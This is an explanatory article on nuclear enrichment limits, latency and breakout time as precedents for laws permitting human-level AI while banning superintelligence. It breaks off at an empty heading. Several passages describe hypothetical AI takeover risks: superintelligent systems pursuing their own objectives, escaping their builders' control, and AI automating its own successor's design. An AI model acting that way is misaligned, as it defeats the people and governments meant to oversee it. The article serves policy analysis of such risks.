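# Nuclear enrichment limits and latent capability as precedents for permitting human-level AI while banning superintelligence

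## How nuclear limits separate civilian use from weapons, and the limit proposed for AI

A nuclear enrichment limit is a legal cap on how far a country may concentrate the isotope of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Below the cap, the country can make fuel for power stations. The same machines can enrich the uranium further to make material for a bomb. An intermediate line is a limit like this one, which separates a permitted capability from a forbidden one on the same technical path.

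Some people want the law to allow artificial intelligence up to roughly human ability and ban systems far beyond it, usually called superintelligence. Nuclear control has been the obvious comparison for some years. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, recalls in the magazine Asterisk that OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 of an eventual need for "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

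### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes, or versions of the element, that differ only in their number of neutrons. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus tends to split, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a reaction alone, because it mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting.

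Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the share needed depends on the use. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapon designers want more than 90%, because a bomb needs more uranium when the share of uranium-235 is lower. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren, gives 93% as the figure often cited as ideal. An explosive becomes possible in theory at about 20%, but it would be far too heavy to be practical. The IAEA classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or more. It considers highly enriched uranium "direct use" material, meaning that a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further.

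| Share of uranium-235 | Usual name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | Feed for enrichment plants; fuel for a few reactor types, such as Canada's CANDU |
| 3–5% | Low-enriched uranium | Nearly all commercial power reactors |
| 5% to just under 20% | High-assay low-enriched uranium | Most advanced reactors now in development |
| 20% and above | Highly enriched uranium | Naval reactors, some research reactors |
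| About 90% and above | Weapons grade | Nuclear weapons; also some research reactors that make medical isotopes |

Uranium's properties don't change abruptly at any of these enrichment levels. Iran had enriched uranium to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, calls that a short step from weapons grade, and Holdren points out that 60% material would already make a powerful explosive, though a heavier or weaker one than weapons-grade uranium would.

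The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using the tiny difference in their mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before.

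The same process can enrich uranium for weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a cascade for reactor fuel differs from one for weapons in how the operator connects the machines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise warns in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) that a country that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange them for either purpose. A country with a plant sized for a single power station also has far more capacity than a small arsenal requires. A large power reactor burns about 20 tonnes of 5% fuel a year, while a bomb takes some tens of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. By Holdren's calculation, about 2,900 modern centrifuges would keep one such reactor in fuel, and the same machines could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

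Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, forms inside ordinary reactors. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, until somebody reprocesses the fuel by dissolving the rods in nitric acid and separating the plutonium out (Carnegie Endowment, *A Plutonium Primer*, 2004). The United States developed this method for its wartime weapons programme and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Civilian interest came later, from a fear that cheap uranium would run short. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers that fear unfounded (*The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a first bomb. A percentage cap is little help,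 because the agency counts plutonium of almost any isotopic mix as direct-use material. Plutonium therefore has no counterpart to low-enriched uranium, and controls have to apply to the reprocessing plant and its output.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main legal barrier between civilian programmes and bombs is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, on terms set out in three articles.

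- Article II forbids these states to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or to seek help in making them.
- Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards cover all such material in all peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory or under its control.
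- Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. Members also undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), Mark Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, concludes that the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing as long as a state does not use them to make weapons. He bases this on the negotiating record. American diplomats told other delegations that states could enrich and stockpile uranium under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the US Senate the same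 in 1968. However, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel-making technology, and the negotiators did not adopt them.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reads the same history more strictly, arguing in *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* that there was never a consensus that members could make nuclear fuel. It says diplomats from Britain, Sweden and some developing countries wanted fuel-making excluded because they saw it as the activity the treaty was meant to prevent. Both sides agree that the treaty grants no explicit right to enrich, but they differ on whether the lack of a ban amounts to permission. Practice supports Goodman's view that it does, since Japan, Germany and the Netherlands run large enrichment or reprocessing plants as members in good standing. But the permission is conditional. A state that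 hides nuclear work from the IAEA loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful, as Iran did after the agency confirmed undeclared activities there in 2003.

Any cap on enrichment therefore needs its own agreement. The best-known is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal that capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% for a limited period in return for sanctions relief. Countries that sell nuclear technology have instead restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. When President George W. Bush offered reliable supplies of reactor fuel in 2004 to countries that would renounce both technologies, some governments suspected he was trying to take away a right they believed they had. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that without an added limit, a state can meet its obligations while coming within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

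The nuclear precedent is complicated because the NPT, which almost every country has joined, draws its line at the bomb itself. The limits short of the bomb, which are the closer model for AI, come from narrower arrangements that governments had to negotiate or impose in addition to the treaty.

### Latency, threshold states and breakout time

A country has nuclear latency if it has the technology to make bomb material but no bomb. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a country as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. They find that 32 states have had one at some time, in addition to the ten that obtained weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, explains that these plants matter because bomb material is the most critical ingredient, and a country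 that can already produce it may be only a few months from a weapon.

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) use "latency" more narrowly, to mean the capabilities a country accumulates unintentionally through a peaceful programme, with no plan for a weapon. They call it "hedging" when a country builds up the same capabilities on purpose and then holds back. The distinction is sensible but hard for foreign governments to apply, because they can locate a plant more easily than they can establish why it was built. The broader meaning, which concerns only what a country is able to do, is more useful for comparing limits.

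A threshold state has enough latent capability to build a bomb fairly quickly if it chose to. Levite and Dalton set the standard at one or more explosive devices within roughly three to six months of a decision, while acknowledging that specialists have no agreed definition or measure. They also require that the state intend to reach the threshold. Japan is a threshold state if judged by capability alone, since it has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s and could probably develop weapons within months. It probably does not qualify once intent is considered, because there is little public evidence of an active plan to keep that option open.

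Breakout time is a still narrower measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The time this takes depends on a country's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it has already enriched, and to what level. A cap on enrichment level cannot determine breakout time by itself, because a large stockpile or many centrifuges would shorten it even if all the uranium stayed under the cap. The JCPOA therefore restricted all three, aiming to keep Iran at least a year from enough material for one bomb.

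Breakout time leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which includes casting the metal and building the explosive system that compresses it. American officials have estimated that this work would take Iran from several months to a year. Breakout time also leaves out secret plants. The JCPOA's one-year figure assumed that Iran would use declared facilities, although US officials thought it more likely to use hidden ones. Negotiators still liked the measure because it gave them a single number for how much warning other governments would have.

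### The limit proposed for AI

Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. There is no agreed test for either, and whether a system qualifies could depend on the definition used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as performing at human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence as substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If "all" is read strictly, a system that outdid every specialist in one field but trailed an ordinary adult in another would be neither.

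Calls for a ban have moved into politics. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before "another warning shot".

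The proposals share the term "superintelligence" but differ on where to set the limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US Senator Sanders and US Representative Casar, defines "artificial superintelligence" to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would therefore ban human-level AI, although its title mentions only superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) openly calls for stopping before AGI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt progress before any AI could take over AI research.

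OpenAI has asked for looser limits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that in a post of 30 November 2026 the company called on leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Those limits would be above human level and could rise as confidence in safety methods grows.

To enforce any of these limits, governments would need something to measure, and the usual candidate is training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* (Epoch AI) describes the standard count as the sum of operations in pre-training, the long first stage of learning from data, and post-training, the later stages that refine the model. Some laws already use such counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model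 Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US framework, since dropped, that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Those thresholds trigger obligations rather than bans. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring official approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* lists a further cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

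Compute is an appealing thing to limit because it resembles enrichment in some practical respects. It can be expressed as a number, it tends to rise as systems get stronger, and large amounts of it require equipment that is hard to hide. Advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares these resources to highly enriched uranium and plutonium because they are probably the limiting factor. In outline, governments would set the limit at a level of compute they expected to be enough for human-level AI but too little for superintelligence. Developers could train and sell models below it, and inspectors would monitor large concentrations of chips to check that nobody trained above it.

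Choosing the threshold for AI has no nuclear equivalent, because physicists know what 90% enriched uranium can do, while nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues concede this and set their threshold low for that reason. Compute also measures what goes into a model, while the purpose of the law would be to limit what the model can do, and better training methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

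The terms used for nuclear latency carry over to AI more easily. For AI, breakout time is the time it takes to get from a permitted system to a forbidden one. A company or country with a human-level model, and enough chips to train something stronger, would be in roughly the same position as a nuclear threshold state. Its breakout time could be much shorter, though, because a human-level AI might help design its successor, while enriched uranium does not help anyone design a better centrifuge. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to automate AI research could produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

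People who take the nuclear comparison seriously disagree about whether it supports an intermediate limit for AI. Some think governments could hold a limit just below superintelligence, much as they have let countries enrich uranium without letting them build bombs. Others accept that limits can work but would set the one for AI well below human level. A third group thinks the comparison is misleading because AI lacks the features that made nuclear limits workable. Which view the evidence supports depends on six questions: what inspectors can measure, how far the permitted level is from the forbidden one, whether anyone would detect a crossing in time, whether those able to cross the limit choose not to, how close to the limit civilian uses need to come, and what happens when an agreement breaks down.

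## The case that a line just below superintelligence can be held

The argument for a limit just below superintelligence has four premises, which are spread across a draft treaty, several opinion articles and one long paper on strategy.

1. Governments have already divided one dangerous technology into a permitted part and a forbidden part.
2. Most of the countries able to cross into the forbidden part have not done so.
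3. Building superintelligence, like building a bomb, takes large physical inputs that outsiders can trace.
4. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else, so every government gains from restraint.

If all four hold, governments could let companies develop AI up to about human level and still enforce a ban on anything far beyond it.

### What the nuclear record contributes

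Advocates of an AI ban say the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that governments can forbid the worst use of a technology without giving up the rest. Most countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants never built a weapon. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison with AI but still describes the IAEA's safeguards as "extraordinarily successful", apart from a failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. It credits the agency with finding several violations and helping to reverse them, except in North Korea. It also counted Iran as a success "thus far", two years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants.

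Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was politically impossible too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The second fact supports a ban on superintelligence less than it seems to, because the ban would have to stop anyone from building the technology, while countries with nuclear weapons have only refrained from using them.

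### Tracing the physical inputs

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the premise about physical inputs. Miotti finds that the industry behind advanced AI is in places even more concentrated than the one behind nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. A few friendly governments could therefore control the supply.

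The data centres are also hard to hide, because the largest use as much power as a small city. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which followed the construction of a big AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025 using free satellite images. Inspectors can use such images to decide where to look, but not to tell what the chips inside are training.

Miotti expects this advantage to fade. As algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, a superintelligence project might within a few years become too small to monitor, and perhaps small enough for a terrorist group to run. He sees this as a reason to act soon. It also means that a limit on physical inputs would gradually stop working unless governments kept lowering it.

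### Why a country might not want to win the race

A nuclear weapon is worth having because it stays under its owner's control. Miotti argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives, so no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building one. A June 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same point and proposes that the UK ban development at home first and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban. On this view, superintelligence should be easier to restrain than the bomb was, because it is less attractive to the country that gets it.

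In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turn this intuition into a strategic argument. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments would know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose the race, for three reasons.

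One reason is that a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have grounds to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict limited. Secrecy would not solve this, because a rival whose spies can't get into the project has more reason to attack, while one whose spies can get in can steal the research and keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project.

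Another risk is loss of control. A system able to defeat every other military could also defeat its builder's. To provide a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave researchers little time to learn to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that the assumptions behind the race make it more likely and more damaging.

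The few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. That would make a coup far easier, so the United States could lose its liberal democracy in a race meant to protect it from China.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better model of a race to superintelligence than a prisoner's dilemma, because the winner might gain so little. People who consider the race inevitable often picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs to one country.

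| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect. Each side needs less certainty when a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

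The model depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The dangers of war, lost control and a coup keep that payoff low.

Another example in the paper shows how much trust an agreement can require. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. On these figures, a government concerned with its own survival builds unless inspections make it more than 90% sure of China's restraint, far above the 11% in the table. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup at home, which would make stopping more attractive. Even so, how good inspections need to be depends on how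 dangerous each government believes its own project is.

Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because a government that trusted its rivals to hold back would have no motive to cheat. Miotti would still prepare for cheating. Under his 2026 proposal, members would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any nonmember that pursued it.

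### Telling a superintelligence project from civilian AI

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets too. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later tied this problem to how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Agreements work best when the uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not yet embedded.

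Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all AI to fail, because the same model can serve an army and a hospital, and both are likely to use it widely. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence has much better prospects. Building superintelligence with current methods would require the very largest data centres, filled with chips that inspectors could identify as AI hardware. Also, no economy would depend on a system that nobody had built yet. Governments could protect their secrets by running military AI in different data centres from the largest training runs.

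The paper acknowledges that a superintelligence project would be harder to distinguish from ordinary work if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms allowed much smaller training runs.

### Where the advocates would set the limit

Few of the people who cite the nuclear precedent actually propose permitting human-level AI. The draft treaty by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, would forbid it. The draft borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it sets two thresholds for training compute:

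- Above 10^24 FLOP, members would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, possessing or using an AI system. This is a tenth of the level at which the European Union places extra duties on developers.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits.

A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, however little compute they need. Members would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. They would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate the creation of an international agency to inspect them. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft asks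 members to share the benefits of the permitted technology, but it permits only AI well short of human ability.

Miotti's later writing sets a higher threshold for superintelligence. The 2023 draft defined it as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains". *The AI Ban We Need*, published in TIME in November 2025, defined it as AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. The June 2026 article calls for banning systems that are vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. It leaves open what should happen to human-level AI. Miotti called for a ban on superintelligence again in September 2026.

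The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in TIME after Donald Trump's election in 2024, comes closer to the intermediate line. It would not restrict existing AI or future single-purpose systems. Developers could build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the proposal gives as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. A human-level system that met this standard would be legal. The treaty would limit risk rather than capability, so it would work only if someone could estimate such a small risk for a system unlike any before it.

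*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) appeals to precedent more broadly, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. This comparison does not by itself indicate how capable a legal AI system could be. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote the paper with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Robinson had earlier opposed the pursuit of superintelligence in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and spoke in favour of "human-centred AI", a phrase that could include or exclude human-level systems.

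Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, also left the level open. In September 2026 she called for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas in *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future, but did not say what the agreement should forbid. She also urged humanity to give up nuclear weapons altogether, so she was comparing AI with the weapons themselves, not the civilian programmes that the treaty allows. A month earlier she had told Arab News, in *Can Ivonne A-Baki restore trust in a UN where 'nobody trusts anybody'?* (2026), that the UN's basic problem was a lack of trust, which is also the obstacle in Katzke and Futerman's model.

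### What would have to be true

The precedent supports a limit just below superintelligence only if inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from a human-level one. Katzke and Futerman compare superintelligence projects with civilian AI in general, which is an easier distinction to draw. Developers might train a human-level system in the same giant data centres, and with the same chips, as a superintelligent one. Katzke and Futerman suggest aiming a treaty at "projects developing frontier general purpose systems", which could cover human-level AI too.

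The limit would also have to leave governments enough time to respond, even if the permitted systems could help design their successors. MIRI prefers a lower limit because of that risk. The gap between these systems and superintelligence would be manageable only if the remaining work was slow or still required hardware that inspectors could see. That hardware would have to stay large for as long as the ban lasted, or governments would have to lower the cap faster than algorithms improved.

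For the line to hold, human-level AI would have to satisfy most demand for stronger systems, as reactor fuel satisfies most civilian demand for enriched uranium. There is some reason to expect this. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain more from spreading human-level AI through its economy than from being the first to develop it. Johnnie Moore, another signatory quoted by the Future of Life Institute, wants rapid development of powerful tools that cure diseases and considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

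Finally, each government would have to believe that superintelligence endangers whoever builds it, and that its rivals believe this too. A leader who felt confident of controlling the system would have a reason to race for it. Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than verification, and Miotti says most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

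## The case that the line must be drawn much lower

Other people who take the nuclear record seriously think an agreement should also forbid the steps leading up to the banned one. If those steps are legal, a government can do most of the work without breaking the agreement, which then depends on the government's good intentions and on somebody noticing in time if they change. American officials made this argument about nuclear weapons within a year of Hiroshima.

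### Safe and dangerous work in 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to prepare a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee took technical advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March.

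The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries would outlaw the bomb, develop atomic power themselves and let inspectors check on them. They found peaceful and military work to be "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a country could complete most of a bomb programme legally.

The consultants had several objections to relying on inspection. Inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the people running the plant. A single plant using gaseous diffusion, an early method of enrichment, would need about 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work. They worried most about rivalry between nations, because a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

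*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead to transfer dangerous work from nations to an international authority, which would own and run the plants. It called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The report divides the field as follows.

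| Open to countries and companies | Reserved for the international authority |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors using "denatured" fuel | Enriching uranium by any known method |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel, with some supervision | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that separate it |
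| | Research on atomic explosives |

This line was far lower than any in force today, since it put even uranium mines on the forbidden side. Its advantage was that a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it. Inspectors would still have to search for secret plants, but they would no longer have to work out whether a legal one was serving a bomb programme.

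The consultants warned that the line "will not stay fixed". They thought the authority should do its own research so that it could redraw the line as the technology changed.

### The correction on denaturing

Denaturing means mixing a fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which makes it unsuitable for a bomb but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes. Uranium-235 is mixed with uranium-238, so denatured uranium is roughly what people now call low-enriched uranium. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

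The public thought denaturing was a stronger safeguard than it was. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened some of its leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, to clarify. The State Department published their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the plan. The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe, and that with some materials it would weaken a bomb without preventing one.

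They also explained that the delay depended on what plants a country already had. A country with no separation plant would probably need one to three years to build one and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had a plant would need only some months. Other governments would be unwise to count on even a year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

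The correction undermined denaturing as a safeguard, but it supported the decision to put enrichment on the forbidden side of the line. Diluted uranium is fairly safe in a country that cannot enrich it, but much less safe in one that has a working enrichment plant. Denaturing has proved even less useful for plutonium, since the IAEA treats almost any isotopic mix of it as direct-use material.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

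President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier respected in Congress, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but, after objections from mining interests, dropped the demand that it own every uranium mine. He said the public had overestimated denaturing. He also added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had.

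The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, then set up controls afterwards. He defended the veto and rejected the proposed inspections as incompatible with national sovereignty. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it. The negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test.

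Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, attributes the plan's failure to miscalculation as well as to US-Soviet rivalry. The plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly. American estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, which encouraged US officials to think they could insist on their own terms. The demand over the veto gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse, and by 1948 a US Senate committee was defending the veto over the use of force. Denaturing mattered little, partly because Baruch's own side had come to doubt it.

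Wu distinguishes between whether a system of control would work and whether governments would accept it. The Baruch Plan failed to win acceptance, so nobody learned whether international ownership would have worked. Governments later settled for national plants under inspection, which the 1946 consultants had considered hopeless. This arrangement has done better than they predicted, since most countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing capability never built a bomb.

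### Giving up enrichment altogether

The idea of keeping the dangerous plants out of national hands survived in a more modest form, with commercial suppliers replacing the international authority. American companies cannot sell reactors to a country until its government signs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first in which the partner gave up both enrichment and reprocessing.

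The UAE had already announced in 2008 that it would buy fuel abroad and do without these technologies. Article 7 made that policy a legal obligation. If the UAE broke it, the United States could stop cooperating, demand the return of what it had supplied and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In exchange, the UAE could import reactors and low-enriched fuel for 30 years, and the United States agreed to try to keep the fuel supply reliable. The UAE could send spent fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing, but it would need American consent to bring any separated plutonium home.

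Zero enrichment is the position that a country should not enrich uranium at all, whatever the purpose. The United States pressed it on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Its supporters reason that a cap on enrichment level leaves the most important equipment, the centrifuges, in place. A country with centrifuges can break the cap by running or connecting them differently, while a country without them has to build a plant first, which takes longer and gives others more chances to detect it. Any centrifuge plant would be a breach, so inspectors would not need to argue about percentages or stockpiles. The country should also lose little electricity if it can rely on foreign fuel. Arms Control Today (2009) describes American support at the time for a system in which a few countries would enrich uranium and guarantee supplies to the rest.

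The UAE made a similar argument for its own decision. Its embassy wrote in *President Obama Advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* that relying on foreign fuel "breaks the link to future militarization".

### A wide margin for AI

The most detailed proposal for a low line in AI is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would need neither.

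The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could go on using existing models, but developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft treats anyone who breaches the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. As with the 1946 rule on national enrichment plants, inspectors would only have to establish what a developer did. Members would also promise not to do anything that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, since nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

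Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because a limit set too high could allow a system that nobody can control, which is much worse than losing some useful AI to a limit set too low. They also compare their task with that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has held down the number of nuclear states although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure, because a single one would defeat its purpose.

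Stopping early would also make the limit easier to enforce. Once somebody had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone who could run it, which would take much more intrusive inspection. The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it might find better algorithms that made up for the limits on hardware. The draft is designed for a world where nobody has yet trained such a model.

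### Limits on research

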